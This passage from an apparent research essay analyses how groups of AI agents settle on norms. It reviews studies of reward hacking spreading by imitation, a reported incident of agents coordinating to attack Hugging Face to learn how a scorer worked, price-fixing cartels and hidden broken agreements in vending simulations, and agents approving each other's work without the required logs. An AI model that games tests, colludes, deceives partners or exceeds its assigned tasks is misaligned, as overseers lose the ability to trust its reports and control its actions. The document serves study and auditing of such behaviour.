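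Copies stop behaving alike when their instructions differ. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents running on the same model each had to convert the same program to a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage their work. The instructions led to the conflict, but the model's dispositions affected how it ended. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of the 120 runs ended in a truce, although in some of them one agent had first locked the others out. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or remained unsettled after four hours.

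Agents with a common objective may still follow different conventions. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, argue that many systems specify what agents tell each other but not how they should choose among workable ways of cooperating. One agent may divide up the task while another expects to debate it, and a small change in a prompt or in random sampling can switch the whole group to another pattern. Two methods for settling a group on one pattern improved accuracy on reasoning and planning tests by an average of 4.3 and 8.5 percentage points over comparable methods. This supports the argument indirectly, since accuracy may improve for other reasons.

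### The pull of the majority

Agents that can see each other's choices may converge even if they start out divided. De Marzo and colleagues (*Science Advances*, 2026) describe this with a single number they call the majority force. In their simulations, one agent at a time sees what all the others currently prefer and then chooses between two arbitrary labels.

Let *m* be the share of the group that prefers the first label minus the share that prefers the second. An agent then chooses the first label with probability

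P = ½ [1 + tanh(*βm*)],

where *β* (beta) is the majority force and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and equals 0 at 0. If *β* is 0, the agent ignores the others and chooses each label half the time. The higher *β* is, the more closely it follows the majority.

Suppose 60 percent of the group prefers the first label, so *m* is 0.2. If *β* is 0.5, the next agent has a 55 percent chance of choosing that label, and the majority tends to shrink. If *β* is 2, the chance is 69 percent, and the majority tends to grow. A small majority tends to grow only if *β* is above 1, because tanh(*βm*) is then close to *βm*, which must be larger than *m* for new choices to favor the majority more strongly than the group already does. The majority grows until *m* = tanh(*βm*). At that point, about 83 percent of the group agrees if *β* is 1.2, and about 98 percent if *β* is 2.

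De Marzo and colleagues found that the majority force was stronger in models that were better at understanding language and weaker in larger groups. Groups of agents running the same model therefore could not reach consensus above a certain size. For the strongest models they tested, this limit was on the order of a thousand agents, roughly ten times the size of a typical informal human group. Those models are now old, so current ones may have different limits.

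The formula contains no payoffs, and neither label has an advantage. The majority force determines only whether the group settles on one label. If it does, the winner tends to be whichever label got ahead by chance in the early rounds.

Workers often slightly prefer one option, and adding a constant to *βm* in the formula can represent this preference. Suppose *β* is 2 and each worker would choose lenient checking 70 percent of the time if its peers were evenly divided. A group that starts evenly divided then becomes about 99 percent lenient. But a large group in which everyone starts out strict can remain about 93 percent strict for a very long time, so someone who observed only that group would misjudge which option its members prefer.

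### Cheating that spreads by exposure

Workers may also copy a peer because they have learned something from it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They were instructed not to write code around the test and to report any task they could not complete as specified. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

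Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone, while 33 percent of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be labeled accepted. Thirty of 68 single agents cheated after reading this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record but not the sentence. The first agents to cheat were therefore responding to what the system seemed to reward.

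The spread of cheating is harder to explain by rewards, because in Vaid's tasks, unlike in the review game, a teammate's choice did not change whether an agent's own code would pass. Yet 94 percent of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the team's record cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent. Unlike agents in the majority-force model, these agents didn't need to see most of the group do something before copying it.

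Vaid considers two explanations. An accepted cheat may work as permission, or it may show agents how to pass a test that honest code cannot pass. The evidence supports both:

- When Vaid changed only the label, agents copied the same cheat far more often if the record called it accepted. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent.
- Most agents still copied a cheat that the record labeled rejected. When an AI reviewer did the labeling, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 workers that then saw the cheat copied it.

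Agents' later work was also influenced by what they had seen, at least while it stayed in their context. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent, respectively.

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the unlabeled code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. The share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. The share was 44 percent among agents with at least one cheating neighbor and 2 percent among the rest. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.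 The cheating that spread was apparently a way of dealing with one faulty test, and it did not become a general norm.

Honest agents could limit the spread of cheating by speaking up early. After a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82 percent copied one already labeled as accepted in the record. With one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. Two teams with the same tasks and instructions could therefore end up with very different rates of cheating, depending on whether the warning or the acceptance came first.

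Unlike the models that followed their peers, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a GPT model did.

### When peers matter and when they don't

A second experiment found a much smaller average effect. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) randomly assigned 420 teams of three agents to a scripted teammate that said it had cheated on its own task, said it had honestly reported the faulty test, or said nothing. Each agent had a different task, so it could not copy the teammate's code. Agents cheated 62.9 percent of the time with a silent teammate, 66.2 percent with a cheating one, and 55.7 percent with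 an honest one.

These averages conceal large differences between models, as the table shows for four of the seven.

| Model | Silent teammate | Honest teammate | Cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% cheated | 45% cheated | 98% cheated |
| Kimi K3 | 83% cheated | 73% cheated | 77% cheated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% cheated | 100% cheated | 100% cheated |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% cheated | 0% cheated | 0% cheated |

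Timing explains part of this. The teammate sent its message only after every agent had run its tests once. By then, 86 percent of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents had already written code that passed the faulty test, compared with 20 percent of the DeepSeek agents. Those GPT-5.6 Sol agents never read the message. Most of the Claude agents read it, but it did not change how they handled the test.

Peers may also have had less influence than in Vaid's experiments because of the instructions, which told every agent that the task would be accepted once all tests passed and that it had already failed three times. Vaid found that a similar statement about acceptance produced cheating by itself. If incentives and pressure already lead most agents of a model to cheat, a peer can do little to increase cheating.

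The teammate also affected how agents justified themselves. Among agents that cheated, 13.7 percent described cheating as normal or common after hearing from a cheating teammate, compared with 3.4 percent when they heard nothing. Some called it "the team norm", although only one scripted teammate had mentioned it. An auditor reading this might think the team had an established practice, when the agent had inferred one from a single message. Such statements are still useful evidence of imitation, because the researchers assigned the message at random.

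### Whistleblowers and joiners

Groups can also develop norms without a planted cheater. In a study of research agents by Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind, some agents cheated and others reported it to the group. According to Vaid, the agents that objected had no tools to stop the cheating from spreading. In Vaid's own results, warnings lost most of their effect once the system had accepted a cheat, which suggests that timing may also have mattered in the DeepMind study. If so, a norm against cheating can fail to take hold even when many agents support it.

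The incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the largest known case of agents joining in what other agents were doing. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI says it intends agents to work in isolation in most training and evaluation, but some of these agents found a way to leave messages for one another. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research later investigated the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the resulting message board and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

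The share that joined is higher than these totals suggest. Some of the 1,200 had used the board only before the afternoon of July 11, and the 700 were the vast majority of those active that afternoon. But the 1,200 were a small and unusual part of all the agents launched. Most had been given a task that was unintentionally impossible, and they found the board while looking for a way to cheat, so the figures don't show how likely an ordinary agent would have been to join.

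These agents had a common interest because they faced the same problem. If one found a general way to make the automated scorer pass an impossible task, all of them would benefit. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had reached a solution and disqualify those that had cheated, but METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented any such check. The group had therefore coordinated around a mistaken belief about its incentives, which nobody on the board could easily correct.

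Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task in order to produce information for the others. In a game where everyone benefits from such information, an agent that cares only about its own score would leave the risk to others. But some of these agents believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had little to lose. They therefore sacrificed less than it first appears, although this doesn't explain why they helped.

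Peer influence was part of the explanation. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation reports, citing a talk by OpenAI, that one agent gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue the attack. METR found that agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway. Newcomers also arrived at a board that already had projects, shared findings and rules for who could stop or veto an action, which made joining the obvious course for an agent that wanted help.

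Leadership mattered, though theories of equilibrium selection mostly leave it out. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active. When METR sampled 30 agents, 9 had received work from the coordinator, directly or through other agents. Such a coordinator can select an outcome by telling others what to do, if they tend to accept its assignments.

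Training may have made the agents defer to one another. OpenAI says that in a fraction of cases it lets models delegate work to other agents, which can then communicate. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator contributed to their deference. OpenAI's technical report on the incident also discusses reward hacking, and it describes persistence as valuable but capable of amplifying misalignment. If a model trained to keep trying is given an impossible task and a group that has a plan, it might join the group without having any goal beyond passing the task.

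The evidence has gaps. METR had to delegate much of its analysis of more than a thousand long transcripts to AI agents that were often unreliable, and a small fraction of the communication is missing. Anderson points out that, for these tests, OpenAI had also switched off some monitoring and used models with reduced refusals. Most importantly, nobody assigned agents to the board at random, whereas Ozer and colleagues did randomize their scripted teammate. Agents already looking for a way to cheat were more likely to find the board, so we cannot tell from the records how many of the 700 joined because of their peers and how many would have attempted something similar alone.

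## Price-fixing and mutual approval under fixed incentives

The agents in the Hugging Face incident misjudged how the scorer worked, so it is hard to tell what behavior their incentives should have produced. In simulated markets and checking tasks, the payoffs are explicit and stay the same when researchers replace one model with another. We can therefore work out what an agent that cared only about its payoff would do and see which models do it.

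### A price floor by the third round

In a Bertrand game, sellers of the same product each set a price and customers buy from the cheapest. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in such a game, each paying a wholesale price of 10 and trying to maximize its own profit. With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost immediately. In round 1, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on price floors. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny, which Anthropic also counts as collusion.

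If such a game lasts only one round, incentives predict almost no profit. Suppose four sellers all charge 15 and share 120 customers, so each sells 30 units and earns 150. A seller that drops its price to 14.99 gets all 120 customers and earns 598.80, so a common price of 15 is not an equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to lower prices until undercutting no longer raises profit. With three or more sellers that don't randomize their prices, customers pay at most one cent above the wholesale price in equilibrium.

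Over many rounds, the sellers can threaten to punish undercutting. Suppose they all charge 15 until someone undercuts, and then charge 10 forever. A seller that keeps charging 15 earns 150 in every round, while one that undercuts earns almost 600 once and nothing afterwards. Continuing to charge 15 is at least as good if *δ*, the weight of the next round relative to the current one, is about 3/4 or more. With *n* sellers the threshold is roughly 1 − 1/*n*, so it rises from 2/3 for three sellers to 7/8 for eight.

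The patience needed to sustain a price floor hardly depends on the price. Sellers patient enough to sustain 15 could also sustain 11, or 20 if customers would still pay it. This is an instance of the folk theorem, so both a cartel and a price war are consistent with the incentives. The private channel let the agents settle on one of many possible floors without changing any payoffs. A cartel would be harder to explain if the agents knew which round was last, but Anthropic doesn't report what they knew about the game's length.

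The matched prices are weaker evidence of collusion than the agreed floors. Four sellers that all charge 10.01 also have matching prices, but they are competing as hard as they can. Distinguishing collusion from competition requires knowing how far the price was above 10, which Anthropic doesn't report for the games without communication. Similar agents may also arrive at the same price without paying attention to one another.

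Two small pilot markets in *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), run with the model GPT-6-Luna, show that prices can be misleading evidence of whether sellers are colluding. In an auction market, all five sellers' asking prices matched every hour in each of five sessions. Yet four of the sessions traded between $86.68 and $90.50, near or below the competitive price of $90. Each seller had only one lot to sell per hour, so none could gain by undercutting the others.

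The second pilot used two-seller markets in which the one-round equilibrium price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.93. Three of the five markets settled into a range around the monopoly price, which Cahyono counted as collusion. In the other two, prices stayed above the monopoly level, where both sellers would have earned more by charging less. New sellers had started near the highest price the prompt mentioned. Judging collusion only by how far prices exceeded $1.47 would have mistaken this poor pricing for especially successful collusion.

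### Vending-Bench Arena

Longer simulations give models more opportunities to negotiate and break promises. In Vending-Bench, a benchmark from the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending business for a year and tries to end with as much money as possible. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at one location and can email one another. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), customers in the Arena almost always pick the cheapest option, so the market resembles the Bertrand game.

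The agents know that the year will end, so, as in a pace game of known length, they would never form a cartel if they all cared only about money and were sure of one another's reasoning. If either condition fails, an agent can gain by cooperating for months and then undercutting its rivals, or by staying out of a cartel and selling below its price. Joining, refusing and cheating are then all consistent with the incentives, and different models have done each.

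Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel, as Futurism reported. According to an unofficial summary by Claude World, the model organized the cartel on its own and recruited all three competitors. Andon Labs also found price cartels with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, and describes all three models as deceptive and power-seeking. For example, the models lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

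When Andon Labs tested Opus 4.8 in May 2026, it found no deception or power-seeking of this kind. The model still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. In one case it considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, concluded that the simulation allowed price coordination, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent. It also frequently threatened competitors with a price war if they undercut the agreed price.

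Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, so a change in training can have removed at most its deception and power-seeking. The results also don't show which change in training was responsible, because Andon Labs compared finished models that differ in many ways. One difference is that Opus 4.8 was worse at business. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and it kept its price for Coke well above its competitors' even after sales had stopped. A model that manages its business badly may also miss opportunities to collude.

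Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs in which three models shared a market. Claude Fable 5 initiated every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, and GPT-5.5 never did. In separate internal simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. These samples are small, and a gap at least this large would occur in about one comparison in ten even if both models were equally likely to form cartels.

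Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which may explain part of the difference. But even after accounting for this, Andon Labs found that Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was more than double Opus 4.8's.

Fable 5 started cartels but finished with less money than both rivals. GPT-5.5's refusals to join are hard to interpret. A seller outside a cartel can undercut its members and take their customers, so GPT-5.5 might have refused because it objected to price-fixing or because refusing was more profitable.

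In the next Arena test, Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the models began coordinating prices once they learned that their machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

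Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements for Opus 5, 2 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1 for Kimi K3, according to TechFeed, which cites TechCrunch. In one case, Opus 5 abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, while both competitors undercut Kimi K3's prices.

An agent that cares only about money has good reason to do this. In the four-seller example, undercutting raises a seller's earnings from 150 to almost 600 per round for as long as the others keep their prices up, so the seller profits from hiding the breach. The counts also don't show how reliable each model is, because they omit how many agreements each one made. Kimi K3 may have broken fewer agreements because it had fewer to break.

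A few days earlier, according to TechFeed, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models. That result and the Arena findings can both be correct, though they seem to conflict, because a model can have a low rate of deception overall and a high one in a particular setting. Anthropic tested the model in its standard auditing environments, while the Arena puts models in a long contest where deceiving a competitor can be profitable.

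### When profit is the assigned goal

The Vending-Bench prompt tells the model to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance after one year, so profit is both the incentive and the instructed goal. If a model fixes prices to make money, that is not evidence that it wants money for reasons of its own.

The same problem affects other market experiments. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes a simulated auction in which models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels. Nobody had told them to collude, but the prompt gave them the single goal of maximizing cumulative profit and described their role as a pure execution algorithm. An agent that takes this description literally has no reason to consider anyone else's interests. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) varies the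 model, the agents' ability to communicate, and the pressure they are under. This design can help show how much of the collusion is due to the instructions and how much to the model.

An instruction to maximize profit doesn't determine which limits a model respects. In its reasoning during one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depend on how easily someone could detect the behavior rather than how much harm it does, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation. This pattern could arise if training penalized only misconduct that someone noticed.

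The models also often recognized that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) therefore cautions that the Opus 5 result doesn't prove the model would act the same way in a live business. According to TechFeed, Petersson of Andon Labs responds that people can tell a video game from reality, but nobody has established that models can tell a benchmark from real operations.

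### Approving work without the evidence

In these markets, the instructions and the incentives favor the same behavior. Shi, Zhang and Yang studied a case where they conflict in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026). In each of ten episodes, two agents running on the same model each solved their own task, such as testing Python code or querying a database, and then accepted or rejected the other's work.

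The rule was to accept only after receiving the peer's complete log of tool calls. But the agents could exchange at most 1,000 characters per episode, and the logs averaged 5,289 characters, according to *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. The complete log therefore never arrived, and an agent that followed the rule had to reject every time.

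The prompt told the agents to maximize their total reward while complying with this rule. But the reward depended on whether a verdict was correct, not on whether the agent had seen the log. After each episode, the agents learned whether their verdicts had been right and wrote private reflections that they could read in later episodes.

Across ten models, both agents accepted each other's work in at least one episode in about 94 percent of runs. Rzeczpospolita reports that they did so in 66 percent of all episodes, and that mutual acceptance became the norm in 79 percent of cases. This looks like collusion because the agents earn more points while the organization loses its check on their work, though the harm is modest. When Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment in *PROVE* with the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, the model accepted incorrect work in 10.5 percent of its verdicts.

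### Why approval pays whatever the partner does

Mutual approval resembles the lenient equilibrium of the review game, but the payoffs are different. An agent gets 10 points if its verdict on the peer's work is correct, and another 10 if the peer's verdict on its own work is correct. The agent's verdict affects only the first 10 points. Without the log, accepting earns an expected 10*p* of them and rejecting earns 10(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the peer's work is correct. As Luo and colleagues point out, accepting therefore has the higher expected reward whenever *p* is above 1/2.

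In their experiments, *p* was about 0.87. The table shows each agent's expected points in one episode. Both agents always have the same total because each verdict counts equally for both.

| Agent A's verdict | Agent B accepts | Agent B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 17.4 each | 10 each |
| Reject | 10 each | 2.6 each |

Agent A gains 7.4 points by accepting, whatever B does. Accepting is therefore dominant, and mutual acceptance is the only equilibrium of a single episode. In the review game, by contrast, a worker with a strict peer does best by being strict too. The verification task would have a second equilibrium only if the reward linked the two verdicts, for example by giving both agents 10 extra points when both reject.

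Repetition makes restraint possible in the pace game, but it cannot make constant rejection an equilibrium here. An agent that always accepts expects at least 10 points per episode, while two agents that always reject expect only 2.6 each, so no threat could keep them both rejecting. Each acceptance adds 7.4 points to each agent's total, so two patient agents must together accept at least once per episode on average to earn at least 10 points. Mutual acceptance is best for both, so no conflict of interest would keep them from accepting every time. If the agents cared only about points, mutual acceptance would therefore be nearly the only prediction, and these pairs did not fall into a bad equilibrium when the same incentives also supported a good one.

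An experiment by Luo and colleagues supports this analysis. They trained a version of Qwen3.6-27B to accept work only when the log had arrived. An untrained agent accepted without the log in 72.5 percent of its verdicts alongside another untrained agent, and in 69 percent alongside a trained agent, which seldom accepted. This difference is small enough to be due to chance. The untrained agents accepted about as often whether or not their peer did, as expected if accepting is the dominant strategy.

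The incentives don't explain why the agents rejected at first. In Luo and colleagues' runs, no agent accepted in the first episode. An agent that knows nothing about its peer might consider both verdicts equally good, but learning just once that the peer was right should make accepting look better. The untrained Qwen agents started accepting only after two such corrections on average. The delay is short, but it suggests that the rule had some influence on them.

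When Shi, Zhang and Yang rewarded agents for acceptance itself, mutual acceptance by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72 percent to zero, according to Rzeczpospolita. This fits the incentives even less, since an agent maximizing only points would have accepted every time. The newspaper explains that the model broke the rule only if it could justify doing so by the higher purpose of judging the work correctly. The result covers only one model, but it suggests that the approvals depended on how the model interpreted the reward's purpose, and not only on the number of points.

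### Three routes to mutual approval

The researchers found that agents reached mutual approval in three ways, and Rzeczpospolita names the model most associated with each:

- **Open agreement.** The agents note in their chat that the log won't fit and agree to accept each other's work. Gemini 3.7 Flash did this in 90 percent of cases.
- **Reaction.** One agent accepts on its own and earns the reward, and its peer then lowers its standards too. This was typical of GPT-5.6 Luna, at 62.5 percent.
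- **Silent parallel choice.** Both agents separately conclude that they can ignore the rule. This was most common with Claude Opus 4.6, at 68 percent.

Each agent benefits from accepting regardless of what its partner does, so the agents didn't need an agreement to coordinate. An agreement may instead give them a justification for accepting. In a pair running on a different Gemini model, Cahyono found one agent proposing to accept if the conclusions seemed reasonable, "acknowledging the technical constraints".

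An organization that searched its agents' messages for deals would find most of the cases involving Gemini 3.7 Flash but miss many of those involving Opus 4.6. Yet on the ten task sequences where Luo and colleagues compare the models, Opus 4.6 pairs accepted each other's work about as often as Gemini 3.7 Flash pairs did, in 82 percent of episodes compared with 85 percent.

Luo and colleagues report that, in the original study's records, all 100 Opus 4.6 agents wrote a private reflection relaxing the rule before they first accepted without the log. When an agent was still rejecting, its next verdict was an acceptance 97 percent of the time after such a reflection and never after any other. The pattern was weaker for Qwen3.6-27B, at 64 and 11 percent. The agents seem to have persuaded themselves to accept, although their written reasons may not have caused the verdicts.

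### What differences between models establish

Luo and colleagues compared the ten models, so we can ask whether those that colluded more simply had more to gain. The table shows six of the ten. The gain from accepting is 10(2*p* − 1), where *p* is the share of tasks the model solved correctly.

| Model | Tasks solved | Expected gain from accepting | Episodes in which both accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
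| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83.5% | 6.7 points | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.5% | 8.3 points | 82% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 88.5% | 7.7 points | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 6.4 points | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84% | 6.8 points | 41% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86% | 7.2 points | 14% |

Gemma 4 31B had more to gain from accepting than Gemini 3.7 Flash, but its pairs accepted far less often. Although each row covers only 100 episodes, such a large gap is unlikely to be chance, so something about the models other than their incentives must matter. Incentives predict mutual acceptance, and Gemma's behavior departs from that prediction. An auditor would therefore need to look within the agent to explain Gemma's good conduct, rather than only to explain misconduct.

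Different models differ in many ways at once, so the training experiment is stronger evidence. Luo and colleagues compared Qwen3.6-27B before and after training, with the same prompts, memory and feedback. Mutual acceptance fell from 65 to 1 percent of episodes, while the share of tasks solved barely changed. The trained agents still learned that most of their rejections were wrong, but they drew different conclusions. After such feedback, they wrote a reflection relaxing the rule in 32 percent of cases, compared with 78 percent before training. When they did write one, they accepted in the next episode 9 percent of the time instead of 72. (A keyword search identified these reflections, so the percentages are approximate.)

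This shows that a difference within the agent can change the outcome while the incentives stay fixed, but not what kind of difference it is. Training may have changed what the model believes the rule requires, weakened a habit of acting on its own notes, or made it care more about following the rule than about earning points.

In the market experiments, differences between models are harder to interpret because the incentives allow both collusion and competition. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 might both aim only to maximize their balance but expect different behavior from their rivals. Fable 5 also sends more emails, which would give it more chances to form a cartel. Even models that make the same choice can give different reasons for it. When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it tended to cite the risk of punishment, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited ethics and integrity. A difference between models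 therefore shows that they select equilibria with different probabilities, and a goal of the model's own is only one possible cause.

Some motives are easier to test in the verification task. For example, agents might approve each other's work out of loyalty. In an exploratory test with GPT-6-Luna, Cahyono had an auditor ask each agent whether the complete log had arrived, and an honest "no" took 10 points from the partner. Agents that were already colluding accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work without the log, but they told the auditor the truth in all 60 cases, so they don't seem to have been protecting each other.

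Cahyono also found that the reward was necessary to start the collusion, since none of the 45 pairs that never received it colluded in any of their ten episodes. He concludes that the agents had learned to treat a summary as sufficient evidence, a belief that can outlast the reward that produced it.

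## When an observed equilibrium is evidence about the agents' goals

Two reviewers who approve each other's code without reading it may have a goal of their own, such as getting unvetted code into the release. They could also be responding to how they are scored, following a habit, or mistaken about what counts as enough evidence. The approvals may still be evidence of such a goal, and they are stronger evidence the less often reviewers without it would approve everything too.

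### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule makes this precise. The auditor starts with a prior probability that the agents have the goal and expresses it as odds. After the auditor observes an equilibrium,

new odds = old odds × (selection probability if the agents have the goal) / (selection probability if they follow incentives only).

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it is above 1, the goal becomes more probable, and if it is below 1, less probable.

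Suppose the prior probability of the goal is 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, and reviewers with the goal would settle on mutual leniency 90 percent of the time. If reviewers who follow only their incentives would do so 20 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. The odds become 1 to 2, and the probability of the goal rises to 33 percent. If they would do so 80 percent of the time, the ratio is only 1.125, and the same approvals raise the probability to only 11 percent.

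The numerator depends on which goal the auditor is considering. In the review game, as shown earlier, if leniency has a private value of more than one point, mutual leniency is the only equilibrium, so its selection probability is close to 1. A private value of half a point only raises how confident a worker must be that its peer will be strict before it is strict itself, from 75 to 87.5 percent. Suppose workers' initial confidence is spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent, and each pair settles on whatever worker A does first. Worker A starts out lenient in 50 percent of pairs without the goal and 75 percent with it. The ratio is 1.5, which raises a 10 percent prior that the workers have the goal to about 14 percent. A goal unrelated to reviewing, such as a preference for one programming language, might not change the selection probability.

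### Without a theory of selection

When two copies of one model play the review game, the probability that incentives alone would lead both to be lenient ranges from near zero to near 100 percent, depending on which of the assumptions compared earlier is used. The table shows how this changes the probability that lenient reviewers have the goal, if the prior is 10 percent and reviewers with the goal are lenient 90 percent of the time.

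| Selection probability under incentives only | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 91% |
| 20% | 4.5 | 33% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 17% |
| 80% | 1.125 | 11% |
| 100% | 0.9 | 9% |

The ratio has no upper bound, because its denominator can be arbitrarily small. It can also fall below 1, even outside the extreme case in the last row. Reviewers that want unvetted code in a release, and expect auditors to look for lenient reviews, may check strictly until a release matters to them. If these reviewers are lenient 30 percent of the time and ordinary reviewers 60 percent, the ratio is 1/2, and seeing leniency lowers the probability that a reviewer has this goal from 10 to 5 percent.

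Econometricians have the same difficulty when a model predicts a set of possible outcome distributions instead of a single one. *Robust Likelihood Ratio Tests for Incomplete Economic Models* (2019) treats each hypothesis as a set of probability distributions, one for each way of selecting an equilibrium. The test compares one distribution from each set, chosen so that the test's guarantees hold under any selection mechanism. In the review game, a strong goal gives mutual leniency a probability of 1, while incentives alone allow any probability from 0 to 1. The hardest case for the auditor is a pair that has only the incentives but is always lenient, because the likelihood ratio is then 1. Without some assumption about selection, lenient approvals can therefore never establish the goal. Mutual strictness could refute it, because a worker with a goal that strong has no reason to be strict.

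### "The incentives already explain it"

One response is that an equilibrium is not evidence about goals if the incentives support it. A worker that cares only about its score should be lenient with a lenient peer, and so should one that also cares about many other things. An auditor who treated every best response as a sign of a hidden goal would report hidden goals in workers that have none.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, discusses a version of this objection, which is that agents that keep prices high in a simulated market may be exploiting the equilibrium structure of the task without any real predisposition to collude. The paper replies that one could say this of any simulation result, and that real markets may make coordination easier. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai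 and colleagues, 2026) gives the objection some support. It attributes collusion between pricing agents to each agent's success at its assigned objective rather than to misalignment of the individual agents.

The objection explains why a worker stays lenient once its peer is lenient, but not how both became lenient. The observation would be worthless as evidence only if workers with and without the goal reached mutual leniency equally often. That is nearly true when the incentives leave only one equilibrium. In the verification task, accepting the peer's work paid more whatever the peer did, so the probability of mutual acceptance from incentives alone should be close to 1, and the ratio can't be much above 1. When there are two equilibria, the incentives don't guarantee that workers with and without the goal reach mutual leniency equally often.

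Experiments also show that the outcome depends on which agents are playing. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient language-model agents settled on prices about 22 percent above the one-round equilibrium. Collusion weakened when one agent was less patient than the other, and it broke down entirely when a language model faced a Q-learning agent, a simpler program that learns prices by trial and error. Mixing different language models seems to matter less, since *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that it does not reliably disrupt collusion. These results undermine the claim that equilibrium selection depends on incentives alone, but they do not show that it depends on goals, because patience and learning method are not goals.

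### From selection to disposition, and from disposition to goal

The opposite view is that the equilibrium a group reaches is evidence about its agents because the incentives don't determine which one it reaches. If two groups face the same payoffs but reach different outcomes, the difference must come from the agents or their circumstances. If the circumstances are also the same, it must come from the agents.

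*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* demonstrates this clearly. Two copies of a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 set prices for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximize profit. They averaged 0.44 on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit. The researchers then identified the moments in earlier games that had most raised or lowered later profits. From the model's internal activity at those moments, they derived a steering vector, a direction that separates collusive moments from competitive ones, and added it to the model's activity as it wrote. Steering toward competition lowered the profit score to 0.01, and steering toward collusion raised it to 0.78. The payoffs and the prompt stayed the same, so the difference came entirely from changes inside the agents.

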